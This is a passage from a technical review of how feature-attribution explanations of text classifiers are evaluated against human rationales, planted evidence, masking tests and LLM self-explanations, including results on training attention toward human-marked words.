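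Models that first select words and then classify them did much better. They picked articles with nearly perfect precision and recall in all but one setting. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review indicated the label. The models still selected almost only articles, but they included some from the uninformative half and missed some that mattered. These selections would mislead a reader about which articles influenced the prediction.

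When researchers plant the evidence, they know which words could have helped the model, so unmarked tokens are no longer ambiguous. This still doesn't give a full ranking. With two planted tokens, researchers know only that both rank above the rest, which is also what they would know if an annotator had marked two tokens and rejected all the others.

The main drawback of Bastings and colleagues' approach is its lack of realism. Madsen and colleagues consider it the most valid of the earlier approaches they review, but they note that it only tests whether a method finds known, artificial patterns. A model may behave quite differently on texts without them. In an ordinary review, the evidence may be spread over many words that modify one another, and a method that finds a made-up token may not identify those words.

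### Explanations from large language models

A chat model can explain its answer without an attribution method by listing the words that supported it. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle studied such self-explanations from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. These open models have 7 to 12 billion parameters and are much smaller than today's strongest systems. When a model classified a text correctly, Brandl and Eberle asked it for the words behind its answer and compared them with the words people had marked.

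Agreement with people depended heavily on the task. On English film-review sentences, Cohen's kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On news articles about forced labour, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 and was higher for signs of abuse with clear keywords, such as excessive overtime. On statements about climate change, it was 0.12 to 0.24. The three people who annotated those statements had an average kappa of only 0.36 with one another, so the models had little consensus to match.

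Brandl and Eberle then masked words from the film reviews and news articles and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They compared the self-explanations with human marks and two attribution methods, Gradient×Input and LRP. Masking the words in the self-explanations had the largest effect over the first 5% to 10% of words. Human marks usually had a similar or smaller effect, and LRP did better than Gradient×Input.

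The comparison favors self-explanations and human annotations over attribution methods. Self-explanations and human annotations don't rank words, so Brandl and Eberle masked the words that caused the largest drop first, an order chosen to do well on the test. The attribution methods had to use their own rankings. When Brandl and Eberle masked the words from the self-explanations in random order, the early drop largely disappeared. The results show that the self-explanations contain influential words, but not that the models can identify which of those words mattered most.

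By contrast, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Kamp and colleagues, found that attributions were more faithful than self-explanations and agreed better with human rationales.

Both attribution methods often gave their highest scores to structural tokens, such as the marker at the start of the text. Brandl and Eberle note that a model needs such tokens for its internal processing, so these scores may be faithful. But annotators never saw the markers, so a comparison with human marks should leave them out. On the news articles, the top tokens also included source names, dates and places more often than the human marks did. Annotators did see those words, so this difference is a real disagreement about importance.

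### Training models on human marks

If models don't use the words that people mark, researchers can try to make them. The usual method adds a second goal to training:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{attention}}$$

The first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises attention that differs from the human marks, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. The attention heatmap will therefore agree better with people almost by design, but this agreement doesn't show whether training has changed what the model uses to make its predictions.

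In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained BERT and DeBERTa, a related model, to classify sentiment, hate speech and political stance. They trained some versions to attend to the words annotators had marked. As a control that earlier work had lacked, they trained others to attend to the same number of randomly chosen words, avoiding marked ones where possible. Both kinds of training could improve classification, often by similar amounts. Both also made it harder for the models to memorise randomly shuffled labels, which suggests that training attention helps mainly by adding noise and preventing overfitting.

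They also explained the trained models with SHAP. When attention agreed more closely with the human marks, the SHAP scores did not. Either what the models relied on had changed little, or SHAP could not detect the change.

In a further experiment, Herrewijnen and colleagues planted evidence in 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 film reviews by changing full stops to exclamation marks in positive reviews and to question marks in negative ones. They then tested the models on ordinary reviews and on reviews with the marks reversed, so that a model relying on the punctuation would give the wrong label. The table gives F1 scores for one form of the attention penalty per model.

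| Model and attention training | Reversed, 25% | Reversed, 50% | Reversed, 75% | Ordinary, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| BERT, random words | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| BERT, human marks | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa, none | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| DeBERTa, random words | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| DeBERTa, human marks | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

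Here the human marks clearly helped more than random words did. With punctuation altered in 75% of the training reviews, the human marks raised BERT's score on ordinary reviews from 0.55 to 0.83. BERT still failed on nearly all the reversed reviews, so it followed the punctuation when the punctuation contradicted the text. Some forms of the penalty also produced little or no gain.

SHAP did not reflect this change either. The models' predictions showed that they had become less dependent on punctuation, but measuring how well their SHAP scores matched the human annotations would not have revealed it.

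Kamp and colleagues found in 2025 that the benefit of training on marked words varied considerably by model and task. For BERT, it improved the detection of arguments on new topics by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar ones. The other three models did not improve on new topics. Each model's average performance rose on only 6 to 8 of the 14 dataset versions.

### Which question each reference can answer

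The choice of reference depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and a low score has a different meaning with each one.

| Reference | Question it can answer | What a low score may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Human marks | Would people accept these words as a reason for the label? | The attribution is wrong, the model used other words, or the annotators left evidence unmarked |
| Human marks, for a model limited to selected words | Does the model use the same evidence as people? | The model relies on other words, or the marks are incomplete |
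| Deletion of top-ranked words | Does the output depend on these words? | The attribution missed the evidence, or other words repeat it |
| Masking and retraining | Do these words contain information that a new model cannot replace? | The attribution missed the evidence, or the new model found a substitute |
| Planted evidence | Can the method find words that the model must be using? | The method failed on this model and this kind of pattern |

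Ding and Koehn's consistency tests answer a narrower question: whether a method's scores stay stable when the model's reasons should not have changed.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method on planted evidence before using it on the model of interest. If the method passes and then disagrees with human marks on ordinary text, the disagreement may reveal something new about the model. The next step is to change the disputed words while keeping the text natural. In the invented review, one could replace "9 / 10" with "2 / 10" and see whether the classifier still classifies it as positive.
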